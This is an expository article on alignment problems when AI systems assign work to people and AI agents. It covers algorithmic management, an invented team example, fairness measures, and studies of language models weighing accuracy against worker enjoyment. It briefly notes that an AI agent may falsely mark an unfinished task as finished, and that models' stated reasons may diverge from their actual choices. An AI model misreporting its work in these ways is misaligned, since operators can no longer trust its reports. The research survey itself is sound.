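# Alignment problems when an AI system assigns work to people and other AI agents

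## What it means for an AI system to assign work

An AI system assigns work when its output determines who does which task, whether that is a nurse, a courier or another AI system. Dispatchers and shift managers have long made these choices. Computer scientists call this the role-assignment problem, which Gal and Grosz (2022) define in *Multi-Agent Systems* as identifying the best agent for a particular task. They add that the problem gets harder in large groups that include people, such as disaster response teams, because the software has less direct information about what each person can do and also has to keep people engaged.

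Companies already sell help desks AI systems that assign work. ServiceNow's *Work allocator AI Agent* (2026) fetches tickets from the backlog, compares the support staff's workloads and performance figures, and assigns the tickets. AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step jobs with little supervision, also divide work among themselves. In an experimental feature of the programming tool Claude Code, one AI session assigns tasks to other sessions and combines their results, as Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains. Teams of agents can be very large. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, though OpenAI's staff chose which problem each group worked on.

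In *Working with Machines*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) coined the term "algorithmic management" for "software algorithms that assume managerial functions" and the institutional arrangements around them. They studied the ride-hailing services Uber and Lyft, whose software matched drivers to passengers within seconds.

The practice now reaches well beyond taxis. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* draws on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. It defines "instruction" tools as programs that allocate schedules, activities or clients, or give task instructions. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firms had at least one, compared with 69% in the four European countries and 25% in Japan. Not all of this software is AI, so the figures are upper limits on the share of these firms in which an AI system assigns work.

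Employers may want an AI system to assign work because it could improve results as well as save a manager's time. *Task delegation from AI to humans* (Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues, 2023) cites research by Fügener and colleagues in which human-AI teams did better when the AI system delegated to the person than when the person delegated to the AI system. People delegated badly because they misjudged their own abilities and the difficulty of the tasks.

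### Operator, allocator, workers

The *allocator* is the AI system that decides which worker gets which task. The *operator* is the person or organisation that deploys the allocator and sets its instructions. A *worker* is any person or AI agent who can receive a task. A task's *burden* is the time, effort, risk or unpleasantness it imposes on the worker who does it. An allocator can rarely measure burdens directly, so it depends on each worker's *report*, which is whatever the worker tells it about their burdens, abilities or finished work. A report can also be an action, such as a driver switching an app to "available".

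The allocator's *objective* is the quantity its choices promote, which may differ from what the operator asked for. If a manager writes "share the tickets fairly" but the system always picks whoever closes tickets fastest, its objective is speed.

What suits one of these parties may not suit the others. The operator wants the work done well and cheaply. Workers want bearable hours, decent pay and perhaps some work they like. The allocator may have no interests in the ordinary sense, but its choices still serve its objective, which may match neither the operator's wishes nor the workers'. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people who work with AI systems, five of them in workplaces where the system's output had become the default. A supply chain analyst complained that colleagues who ignored the system broke "everything for everyone else". A crew member at a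 multinational chain described similar behaviour among staff, who followed the system for a while after an inspector's visit, then went back to doing what they liked.

Much of the work on AI alignment is about getting a system to do what its operator intends. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) calls this "direct alignment", whatever the side effects on other people, and uses "social alignment" for a system whose goals also include the welfare of everybody it affects. An allocator can easily have direct alignment without social alignment. Suppose a hotel tells its allocator to keep absences low, and the system gives every unpopular shift to the one cleaner who never calls in sick. The system has done what the hotel asked, but it has harmed a cleaner who gave it no instructions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly considers four parties (the AI agent, its user, its developer and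 society) and treats it as a failure of alignment when a system favours one of them at another's expense, so obeying the user is not enough.

When an AI system assigns work, the problems are largely those of ordinary labour relations. Human schedulers also carry out an employer's wishes at somebody's expense, and unions and labour law exist partly for that reason, so old remedies may still work. But a worker can argue with a human scheduler, who can also be held to account. The crew member whom Lee and colleagues interviewed missed the contact with managers and co-workers that the system had replaced. Without that contact, workers lose much of their chance to negotiate an exception. Responsibility is also less clear. Guggenberger and colleagues note that the law generally holds only people and their organisations responsible, so somebody has to answer for a decision that no person made. In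 the OECD survey, unclear accountability for wrong decisions was the most common worry among managers who used the software, at 28%.

### Asha, Ben and an AI agent

The conflicts are easier to see in an invented example. Asha, Ben and an AI agent have four tasks to finish today, and no task can be split between workers. The agent cannot do the checking, because the point of that task is for a person to review AI output. The table gives the hours each worker would need.

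| Task | Asha | Ben | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Checking AI output | 3 | 4 | impossible |
| Customer calls | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Data work | 6 | 6 | 1 |

Two workers could take the checking and three could take each of the other tasks, which makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 possible assignments. An operator who wants "efficiency" might tell the allocator to minimise total hours. Because the total is the sum of the hours for each task, the allocator can minimise it by giving each task to whoever can do it fastest. The agent gets the drafting (1 hour) and the data work (1 hour), and Asha gets the checking (3 hours) and the calls (2 hours). The total is 7 hours, and every other assignment has a higher total.

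Ben gets no work because he is slower than Asha at three of the tasks and only as fast as her at the fourth, which the agent does faster than either of them. Asha works 5 hours and the agent works 2.

If Ben does the checking instead of Asha, the total rises to 8 hours, because he needs 4 hours for it and she needed 3. But the *heaviest load*, the number of hours assigned to the busiest worker, falls from 5 to 4. Scheduling theorists call this the makespan.

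| Assignment | Asha | Ben | AI agent | Total | Heaviest load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total | 5 (checking, calls) | 0 | 2 (drafting, data) | 7 | 5 |
| Lightest heaviest load | 2 (calls) | 4 (checking) | 2 (drafting, data) | 8 | 4 |

No assignment gets the heaviest load below 4 hours. If Ben does the checking, he works at least 4 hours. If Asha does it, the calls would bring her total to 5 hours, or they would take Ben 4 hours or the agent 6. Giving Asha the checking and Ben the calls also makes the heaviest load 4 hours, but the total is 9 hours.

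The 8-hour assignment is more comfortable for Asha, and it also finishes sooner. If everybody starts at nine and no task has to wait for another, it finishes at one o'clock, and the 7-hour assignment finishes at two. An operator who pays by the hour would call the 7-hour assignment efficient, but an operator with a customer waiting would pick the 8-hour one.

### Four problems

The first assignment puts the load on Asha *because* she is good at the tasks. Any rule that sends each task to the best worker for it will tend to do this, and if the same tasks come back every day, she works 25 hours a week while Ben works none. Burdens may therefore fall unfairly without any biased code or hostile instruction. The crew member in the study by Lee and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern and wondered why one colleague was "always, always at the bar". The crew member guessed that the system assigned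 work by who was faster or better, but nobody there could check.

Hours are also a crude measure of how burdensome a task is. Lee and colleagues found in 2015 that Uber and Lyft's software lowered a driver's acceptance rate equally for every refusal, even when women driving at night turned down male passengers who had no photograph. Driving times alone would not reveal any problem with those rides. Economists have formal tests of fairness that use each worker's own judgment of how burdensome the tasks are, but an allocator can apply them only if it has those judgments.

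The choice between 7 hours and 8 depends on whether taking one hour off the heaviest load is worth one more hour of work in total. An operator who asked for "an efficient assignment" has not said, and may never have thought about it. Any assignment the allocator chooses still implies an answer, so the allocator ends up trading off aims that nobody has stated. ServiceNow describes its product as assigning tickets in a way that "optimizes distribution and operational efficiency", but in Asha's team those two aims favor different assignments. AI systems also differ in the tradeoffs they make. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026) found that language models vary widely in how much accuracy they give up for a worker's enjoyment.

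An objective that suits one setting can also cause harm in another. Gal and Grosz imagine a ride-hailing company that takes software built to keep volunteers engaged in citizen science and uses it on drivers who are about to stop for the day. Persuading a tired volunteer to classify a few more galaxies does little harm, but persuading a tired driver to keep working endangers people on the road.

So far the allocator has had the true hours. Now suppose it has only the hours that workers report, and Asha claims the checking takes her 5. Ben's 4 hours now looks faster, so a rule that minimises total hours moves the checking to him. Asha works 2 hours instead of 5, Ben works 4 instead of 0, and the team's total rises from 7 hours to 8. Any claim above 4 hours has the same effect. This is hard to police because a considerate operator might have chosen exactly the same assignment, so the lie cannot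 be detected from the division of work alone.

If the allocator instead minimises the heaviest load, and breaks ties by the smaller total, Ben is the one tempted to misreport his times. If he is honest, he works 4 hours. If he claims that the checking and the calls would each take him 6 hours, the best assignment based on the reported times gives both tasks to Asha, for a heaviest load of 5 hours, and Ben gets no work.

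Real workers do find such moves. Some of the drivers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed wanted a break without losing an hourly payment for staying online, so they left the app on and parked among other drivers' cars, where they still counted as available but were unlikely to get requests. Guggenberger and colleagues borrow two terms from economics for this kind of problem. "Hidden information" means that the delegator cannot tell what the worker is able to do, and "hidden action" means that the worker does something other than what the delegator wants. Several of the 13 experts they interviewed expected that people who fear replacement might feed an AI system false data to make it perform worse. This is expert opinion, not a measured rate, but the incentive is clear. An AI agent's reports can also be false, for example when it marks an unfinished task as finished. Economists have worked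 out payments that reward honest reporting, at least under some conditions.

The last problem is whether the team will stay together. In the 7-hour assignment, Asha and the agent do all the work. Suppose a client pays a fixed fee for the four tasks and the team splits it three ways, with the agent's share going to its owner. Asha and the owner could offer the client the same work in the same 7 hours and split the fee two ways. Asha and the agent, whose owner decides for it, form a *coalition*, which is any group of workers who could act together, including by leaving. An allocator that considers only tasks and hours can't predict this, because the reason to leave is how the team shares its gains.

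Ben is still useful, because he is the only one who can relieve Asha of the checking or do it when she is ill. Game theorists have two well-known tools for working out how much the others should pay to keep him. The core is the set of ways to share the gains that give no coalition a reason to leave. The Shapley value sets each worker's pay according to what they add on average.

People can also form coalitions against the allocator without quitting. Some drivers in the 2015 study arranged rides with regular passengers by phone and had them open the app only once they were in the car, so that the software would match them with that driver. The company still handled these rides but no longer chose the driver.

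## How people and language models weigh a worker's enjoyment against accuracy

The table of hours for Asha's team doesn't show whether anybody likes the work. Suppose Asha enjoys drafting reports and hates checking AI output. The 7-hour assignment gives the drafting to the agent and leaves her with three hours of checking. Collins and colleagues expect this pattern to spread, because AI systems keep getting better at work that people enjoy, and somebody has to monitor the results.

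An allocator could spare Asha by accepting a slightly worse draft, but it would have to decide how much worse. The economist Herbert Simon asked more generally in 1973 whether organisations should deliberately give up some efficiency to make work rewarding. Collins and colleagues measured how people and 21 language models make this trade-off in practice.

### One project, two candidates

Each participant played a manager who had to assign a "special project" to either a human employee, who would drop their usual task for it, or an AI system. The manager saw two numbers: the employee's expected accuracy minus the AI system's, and how much the employee would enjoy the project compared with their usual task, from −100 (much less) to 100 (much more). The manager could not split the project, offer extra pay or ask the employee.

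The researchers asked everybody to assume that both candidates would take equally long, that the accuracy figure already reflected how hard an unhappy employee would try, and that each project involved a different, randomly chosen employee. Under these assumptions, a manager who favoured enjoyment could not be doing it to get better work or to stop a valued employee from quitting.

Accuracy gaps ran from −35 to 35 in steps of 5, and enjoyment from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, which makes 15 × 21 = 315 tasks. In the first study, 200 people recruited online in the United States judged 63 tasks each, so every task got 40 judgments. The second study had 600 new participants and also labeled each project as low, medium or high stakes. The language models, from seven families, received a prompt with nearly the same instructions. Because a model can answer the same question differently from one run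 to the next, the researchers gave each model every task 40 times.

### The exchange rate

To summarise thousands of choices, Collins and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for decisions with two possible outcomes. It adds up a score for giving the project to the person and converts the score into a probability:

P(person gets the project) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × accuracy gap + b₂ × enjoyment), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

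The weight b₁ measures how strongly the manager responds to accuracy, and b₂ measures how strongly the manager responds to enjoyment. The constant b₀ measures any general preference for people or for AI. For the 200 participants, b₁ was about 0.09 and b₂ about 0.03. Both were clearly above zero, so the participants took enjoyment into account.

The *exchange rate*, b₁ divided by b₂, is the number of points of enjoyment that offset one point of accuracy. It is 3.46 when calculated from the unrounded weights.

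Suppose, as the study did, that Asha and the agent would take equally long to do the drafting. The agent's draft would be 10 points more accurate, so the gap is −10 and Asha's score drops by 10 × b₁. To offset this, b₂ × enjoyment must equal 10 × b₁, so enjoyment = 10 × 3.46, or about 35 points. At 35 points, she is as likely to get the drafting as she would be if she and the agent were equally accurate and she liked the task no more than her usual work. Her chance is higher than this if her enjoyment is 50 points, and lower if it is 20.

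The study could not measure rates above 20 points of enjoyment per point of accuracy. Its smallest accuracy gap was 5 points and its highest enjoyment was 100 (100 / 5 = 20), so an allocator with a higher rate would pick the more accurate candidate in every conflict in the study.

### What people and models chose

People cared more about sparing an employee an unpleasant project than about giving them a pleasant one. Collins and colleagues fitted separate weights for the two cases and found that it took 3.01 points of dislike to cancel each point of the employee's lead in accuracy, but 4.05 points of liking to cancel each point of the AI system's lead.

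Stakes changed the rate a good deal:

| Stakes | People's exchange rate | 95% confidence interval | Enjoyment that offsets 10 points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated | 3.46 | 3.11 to 3.87 | 35 |
| Low | 2.96 | 2.77 to 3.16 | 30 |
| Medium | 4.03 | 3.78 to 4.30 | 40 |
| High | 6.11 | 5.66 to 6.61 | 61 |

As stakes rose from low to medium, people put more weight on accuracy and barely changed the weight they put on enjoyment. They gave enjoyment less weight only at high stakes, and they still gave it some. Their extra concern for dislike was largest at high stakes, and at low stakes it was too small to distinguish from zero.

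Most of the language models also traded accuracy for enjoyment, but at very different rates. When the stakes were unstated, the rates of 13 of the 21 models differed significantly from people's. Eight of those models required more enjoyment for each point of accuracy given up, with rates from about 4 to 25, and the other five required less. GPT-5 usually chose the more accurate candidate and gave enjoyment slight weight. Grok 4.20 mostly gave the project to the employee only if the employee was both better at it and would enjoy it. An allocator that did the same would excuse Asha from the checking she hates, even if she is the better checker, and would rarely let her draft for pleasure if the agent drafts better. Six models reversed the human pattern by giving liking more weight than dislike.

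Stakes affected the models much more than they affected people. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did, and at high stakes, 19 gave it less. The median gap between a model's low-stakes and high-stakes rates was 18.1, compared with 3.2 for people. Five models never let enjoyment override accuracy at high stakes: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol, Llama-3.3-70B and Grok 4.20 in reasoning mode.

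The researchers also counted how much text ten of the models produced while reasoning. All ten produced more when accuracy and enjoyment conflicted. Nine produced less at high stakes than at low stakes, probably because a model that always sides with accuracy has little left to work out.

### A rate that nobody set

The prompt defined the scales but included no instructions for weighing the two numbers. A company that put one of these models in charge of its projects would therefore have a policy on its employees' enjoyment that nobody had chosen, and the policy would change if the company switched models. The policy could change even if both models came from the same developer, because Collins and colleagues also found wide differences within model families.

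The likely reason is that developers' rules leave such tradeoffs open. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, wrote more than 300,000 requests that set one reasonable value against another, and gave them to twelve models. Over 70,000 of the requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from the same developer, differed sharply on more than 9,000. The researchers also found that disagreement was a good predictor of contradictions and gaps in OpenAI's published specification for how its models should behave.

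In the study, "high stakes" meant that the project was very important *for the organization*. An operator who marks a project as important may only want it done carefully, but most of these models would also have given the employee's enjoyment almost no weight in the decision.

The operator would not notice this from a single assignment either. Suppose an allocator with no general preference for people or agents gives Asha a project that the agent would do 10 points better but that would raise her enjoyment by 50 points. This shows only that its rate is below 5. If it gives the agent a similar project that would raise her enjoyment by 30 points, its rate must be above 3. Each choice only narrows the range, and random variation between runs makes the range less certain. The first study used 315 × 40 = 12,600 choices per model.

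Economists use the term revealed preference for this method of inferring what people want from what they choose. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, applied it to investment. They had twelve models choose between portfolios with different returns and risks, then estimated each model's risk aversion, again as a ratio of two weights. All twelve were risk averse, but the strongest aversion was nearly four times the weakest. For models whose internals are public, they could read the strength of a preference from the numerical scores the model gives to its possible answers instead of estimating it from repeated samples, but they still needed hundreds of different pairs of portfolios.

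An allocator's account of what it weighs may not match its choices, though asking for one would be much easier than estimating the weights from those choices. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested such accounts by having models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each with four attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. A regression fitted to earlier choices predicted new choices about 80% of the time, but the attribute the model named was the one with the most influence in the regression only 61% of the time. Some mismatches were near ties, where either answer would be fair. Even so, when the two disagreed, removing the regression's attribute changed the choice in 59% of cases, while removing the named one changed it in 36%. In a more disturbing example, *Utility Engineering* (2025) also used exchange rates and found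 that GPT-4o's choices implied it valued lives in the United States below lives in China, though the model may deny any such ranking if asked directly.

Some evidence, however, suggests that language models can partly report how they weigh factors in a choice. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on example choices that followed random weights, such as how much ceiling height matters in a flat. The models never saw these weights, but the weights they reported correlated at about 0.5 with those implied by their choices. Training on accurate reporting raised the correlation to about 0.75. It also raised the correlation for weights the researchers had not instilled, from between 0.40 and 0.46 to about 0.70. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the best figure for people is about 0.80. These are old models, and newer ones may do better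 or worse. An operator might reasonably start by asking the allocator how much accuracy it would trade for a worker's enjoyment, but Plunkett and colleagues could check such reports only by estimating the weights from the models' choices.

### How far the numbers carry

A real manager does not know that the agent will be exactly 10 points more accurate or that Asha's enjoyment is 35. Collins and colleagues repeated part of the first study with sliders and no printed figures, and the rate among the 39 participants they kept did not differ significantly (2.85, against 3.23 with figures). But a slider still shows precisely what managers usually have to guess. An allocator would also have to guess or rely on the worker's report, which again raises the problem of false reports. At the rate people applied to disliked projects, a worker who claimed the maximum dislike of −100 could cancel an accuracy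 lead of about 33 points.

The participants also all lived in the United States and were not managers answering for results. Nobody had to do the projects that the participants or the models assigned, which may have affected their choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made twenty models carry out the tasks they picked, on the grounds that people's hypothetical choices differ systematically from their real ones and that AI systems' choices might too. How people or models would assign work to a real team is therefore still unknown.

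Each decision in the study was independent and involved a new employee. Giving a stranger one unpleasant project is a much smaller matter than giving Asha the checking every day for a year, and the study did not cover how models spread jobs across a group. Repetition would also make it harder to infer the rate at which an allocator trades accuracy for enjoyment. An allocator that lets Asha draft today may value her enjoyment, or it may care only about next month's accuracy and expect her to quit otherwise. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that the preferences a researcher infers depend on assumptions about how the model plans ahead. Avoiding this difficulty is a good reason to study one-off decisions, but workplaces assign jobs to the same people repeatedly.

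Perhaps the most serious doubt concerns the use of a single prompt with two possible answers. Buchanan and Foster found that their models ranked portfolios fairly consistently, but that the strength of a preference could shift when an option moved within the list, or when they added a third option that was plainly worse than one of the others. If allocators behave the same way, adding Ben as a candidate for a project he would do badly and hate might change whether Asha or the agent gets it, at least in close cases. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found another problem with forced choices. When they let 24 models answer "depends" or "equal preference" in moral dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the ranking of values from the forced choices largely failed to hold. Some of the 21 models might likewise have asked for more information about the employee if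 the format had allowed it.

Most of these doubts probably don't undermine the finding that models differ from one another, since all the models were given the same tasks and wording. The specific rates are less certain, and an operator should test its own allocator with its own prompt before relying on them.

### Should an allocator match the average person?

Collins and colleagues compare models with people but do not recommend a rate for trading accuracy against enjoyment. There is still a decent case for using the human rate when an operator says nothing about enjoyment, because the operator probably expects the allocator to do roughly what a sensible person would do. A rate measured on hundreds of people is also easier to justify than one that emerged from training by accident, or than always choosing the more accurate candidate, which most people did not do.

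However, the preference of "the average person" depends on which people are asked. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on alignment where people disagree, distinguishes between the whole population, a country and a subgroup as possible reference groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that an AI system generally cannot align equally with everyone's preferences. A pooled rate of 3.46 could come from 200 people who roughly agree, or from one group that hardly cares about enjoyment and another that cares a great deal. The workers have the most at stake, and their wishes are more specific than any average. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) surveyed workers about 844 tasks from their own occupations. They favoured automation for 46% of the tasks, even after considering job loss and reduced enjoyment. Asha may be glad to give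 up the data work but angry to lose the drafting.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to matching preferences and proposes that AI systems should meet standards suited to their role. On this view, an AI system that assigns work in a hospital should follow what a good hospital manager owes to patients and staff, whatever online participants would do. This matters for patients because they depend on accuracy, but in the study their interests could affect the decision only through a label about importance to the organisation.

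People's choices may also contain mistakes that nobody would want to copy. *Position* (2026) calls for aligning AI with human aspirations, not human flaws, and would put minimum, non-negotiable standards ahead of people's actual preferences. Whether that counts against the human rates depends on how we interpret them. Collins and colleagues liken the extra weight people put on dislike to loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, which many economists treat as a bias. But a manager who minds making somebody miserable more than failing to delight them may simply be decent, and an allocator that corrected for this would be worse to work for.

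The human average seems most useful as a check. If an allocator's rate is 20 and the human average is 6, the operator should find out why, and may then decide that the difference suits the job. The operator should make that decision, and the workers should have some say in it.

The operator would then have to get the allocator to apply its chosen rate, and describing the operator's values in a prompt may not be enough. Mahajan and colleagues gave models a ranking of 16 values that the models had endorsed, and the models' choices often moved further from it. Stating the rate as a formula looks more promising. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, found that models followed a fairness criterion best when the prompt stated it as a mathematical objective and left out the word "fairness", which otherwise brought in the model's own notions. An operator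 could try the same with enjoyment, for example by telling the allocator to choose the person whenever 3.46 × accuracy gap + enjoyment is above zero. The operator could also train the allocator further. Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model towards a risk aversion of 0.0045 and measured 0.00456 afterwards. No published study has yet tested either method on a worker's enjoyment. Workers could also read a written formula and object to it, and an operator legally required to disclose what its algorithm weighs could disclose the formula.

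## A benchmark in which a language model hands out jobs, and what makes a division fair

Collins and colleagues studied only one-off decisions. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 language models hand out a long series of jobs to the same twelve workers. Their benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, came from the Chinese technology company Tencent in October 2025.

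### One allocator, twelve workers

In the prompt, the model is the mayor of a small town with a large project to finish. The model gives each job to one worker, who earns a commission whether or not the job succeeds, and the others earn nothing. The instructions are to divide the jobs fairly and efficiently, and the prompt opens with a table of each worker's marks on five standard tests.

The workers are smaller language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Their jobs are maths problems and questions that require facts from several documents. When a worker gets an answer wrong, the allocator can give the same job to another worker.

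Shi and colleagues arranged the jobs into 63 sequences of 50. They recorded which workers could solve each job, then grouped jobs that the same workers did well on. The strong workers therefore stay strong throughout a sequence, so the allocator can't avoid the conflict by waiting for jobs that suit the weak ones.

To measure inequality, the researchers used the Gini coefficient, which economists usually apply to incomes:

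Gini = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2 × n² × average of x)

Here xᵢ is the number of jobs that worker i has received and n is the number of workers. The Gini is 0 if every worker gets the same number of jobs. If k of the twelve workers share all the jobs equally and the rest get none, the Gini is 1 − k/12, so it is 0.5 when six workers share the jobs.

Efficiency is the number of jobs solved divided by their total cost. The cost of an answer is its length divided by the speed at which that worker produces text, which roughly amounts to computing time. The final score multiplies fairness by efficiency:

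score = (1 − Gini) × efficiency

After each job, the allocator was shown the current Gini and efficiency and every worker's running totals. Only the last three turns of the conversation stayed in its context, so it could not reread its reasoning from before that, but the totals still showed who had been getting the work.

### Inequality that bought little

The researchers also tested four simple rules that assign jobs without a language model. The fairness rule gives each job to whoever has had the fewest, and breaks ties by efficiency. The efficiency rule picks from the few workers who have solved the most jobs per unit of cost. A hybrid rule picks from the best six, and the random rule picks a worker at random.

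| Allocator | Gini | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness rule | 0.04 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Efficiency rule | 0.75 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 0.41 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.55 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.51 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Random rule | 0.18 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Grok 4 | 0.38 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 0.59 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Hybrid rule | 0.47 | 34.3 | 17.0 |

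The scores differ slightly from the product of the two columns beside them, probably because the researchers averaged over sequences.

DeepSeek-V3 scored best of the 20 models and GPT-5 scored worst. The fairness rule and the efficiency rule each beat all 20, even though Shi and colleagues multiplied the two measures so that ignoring either one would lead to a low score. Random assignment beat 15 of the models.

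Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a "strong default utilitarian orientation", meaning that they put the group's output ahead of equality. The models spread the jobs unevenly. GPT-5's Gini is about what would result if five of the twelve workers had split everything equally and the other seven had got nothing. But an allocator designed mainly to maximize output could have produced far more, since the efficiency rule reached 122 and the models reached between 35 and 69. Compared with the fairness rule, the efficiency rule gains about 12 points of efficiency for each 0.1 it adds to the Gini, while GPT-5 gained about 1. Grok 4 was less efficient than the fairness rule and much less equal.

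"Utilitarian" is an odd word for this. A utilitarian wants the greatest total welfare, and the benchmark measures a worker's welfare by the number of jobs they receive. Somebody receives every job, so total welfare hardly depends on how the allocator divides the jobs. But if a worker's first job matters more to them than their tenth, a utilitarian would spread the jobs out.

A better explanation for some of the models is that they relied on credentials. The number of jobs Grok 4 gave each worker correlated at 0.88 with the worker's marks in the opening table, but at only 0.26 with the worker's actual efficiency. For DeepSeek-V3, the correlation with the opening marks was 0.56. A worker with excellent marks may also be slow, so an allocator that prioritized correct answers would look inefficient on this benchmark. Credentials can't be the full explanation, though, because GPT-5's choices correlated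 with actual efficiency almost as strongly as DeepSeek-V3's did (0.74 against 0.76).

All 20 models date from March to September 2025, several generations ago, and newer ones may divide work quite differently. The general finding that a good chatbot can be a poor allocator may hold for longer. GPT-5, for example, ranked second on a popular leaderboard for conversation but last on this benchmark.

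### A few words in the prompt

An operator can try to change the division by changing the instructions. Shi and colleagues added one of four passages to the prompts of ten models. One passage promised rewards for equal divisions, one threatened penalties for unequal ones, one cited evidence and social norms, and one presented fairness as valuable in itself.

Rewards and threats each raised the fairness figure (1 − Gini) by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 7.3 and 6.3 points, respectively. The appeals to norms and values raised fairness by only 0.03 and 0.02. The effect was strongest for Claude Sonnet 4, whose fairness rose by 0.23 and efficiency fell by 18 points under threat. The best score under any of these prompts was DeepSeek-V3's 34.7, below the fairness rule's 36.5.

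Eight of nine models also divided jobs more unequally when they had to justify each choice in a single sentence. Shi and colleagues take this to mean that models become more utilitarian when they think less, but their detailed figures only partly support this, because five of the nine became more efficient and four became less so. Hunyuan-TurboS's Gini coefficient rose from 0.55 to 0.74, and its efficiency fell by a third. An operator that cuts an allocator's reasoning to save money could therefore get a more unequal division and less work done.

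An operator that wants an even division can more simply write the rule in ordinary code. The rule "give the job to whoever has had the fewest" takes a few lines, and in this benchmark it worked better than any model with any prompt.

### Models judging their own share

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, in the opposite role, as recipients judging whether their share was fair.

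The questions described four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure and listed what each piece was worth to the person answering. In an earlier study, 150 people, mostly from the United States and Canada, had each answered ten questions. Han and colleagues gave every model the same 1,500 questions in the same order. Some questions asked whether the share was acceptable. Others offered a swap with another pirate, and the researchers counted a refusal to swap as a judgment that the share was fair.

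The divisions met different standards of fairness. In an *envy-free* division, no pirate prefers another's share. In a *proportional* one, each of the four pirates gets at least a quarter of the treasure's value, as they value it. Weaker standards allow some shortfall, such as envy that would disappear if one item were removed from the envied pirate's share.

People and models agreed that envy-free divisions were the fairest, but the models were stricter about other divisions. People accepted shares that met only a weaker standard about half the time, while the most advanced reasoning models almost never did. Models matched the answer of the person they were paired with 55% to 67% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra matched 61% of the time, less often than the much smaller Phi-4. No model could have reached 100%, because people often disagreed about the same question.

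The wording of the question strongly affected people's answers. They judged 73% of shares fair when asked whether the share was acceptable, but only 31% when offered a swap. GPT-5.6-Terra judged few shares fair either way (30% and 26%). When a swap would have benefited both pirates, every model took it more than 80% of the time, while people took it less than half the time. Quite a few people made swaps that helped the other pirate but left themselves worse off, which most of the models never did.

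Han and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of three models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models usually checked whether it was proportional or envy-free. When offered a swap, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the division was envy-free. An operator can therefore choose a standard of fairness without noticing, by how it phrases the decision. The researchers recommend asking the model to name the standard it applied.

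A model that is stricter about fairness than people are could hurt the people it represents. If Ben's AI assistant negotiated his tasks and insisted on perfect fairness, it might reject a division that Ben would have accepted. The researchers tried to bring two models closer to human judgments by training them on the participants' answers. One mostly learned to give the most common answer, and the other became far less accurate on the questions about swaps.

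### When the job is a burden

Workers in the Tencent benchmark want jobs because each one pays a commission, much as couriers paid per delivery want more deliveries. But for workers on fixed salaries, another task is only a burden. A fair division then has to spread tasks that nobody wants, which economists call chores.

The definitions of fairness change slightly for chores. Mahara (2025), in *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores*, writes cᵢ(S) for the burden that a set of tasks S would impose on worker i. If Aᵢ is the set that worker i receives, the division is envy-free when, for every pair of workers i and j,

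cᵢ(Aᵢ) ≤ cᵢ(Aⱼ)

Each worker judges everybody's tasks by how burdensome those tasks would be for them. Ben can work longer than Asha without envying her if her tasks would take him at least as long as his own.

An envy-free division of whole tasks may not exist. With one task and two workers, whoever gets the task envies the other. Researchers therefore often use a weaker standard, *envy-freeness up to one task*, in which any worker who envies another would no longer do so after dropping one of their own tasks. A division is *proportional* if each of n workers bears at most 1/n of the burden that all the tasks together would impose on them. An allocator can also minimise the heaviest load, which protects the busiest worker without comparing anybody's tasks.

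The table applies these tests to Asha and Ben, with burden measured in hours. The agent does the remaining tasks, and the Gini coefficient covers only Asha's and Ben's hours.

| Total hours | Asha | Ben | Gini | Heaviest load | Envy between Asha and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 (checking, calls) | 0 | 0.50 | 5 | Asha envies Ben, even if she drops a task |
| 8 | 2 (calls) | 4 (checking) | 0.17 | 4 | None |
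| 9 | 3 (checking) | 4 (calls) | 0.07 | 4 | Asha envies Ben unless she drops a task |
| 11 | 5 (checking, calls) | 5 (drafting) | 0 | 5 | Asha envies Ben unless she drops a task |

The 7-hour assignment fails even the weak test. If Asha dropped the checking, she would still have 2 hours of calls while Ben had nothing to do.

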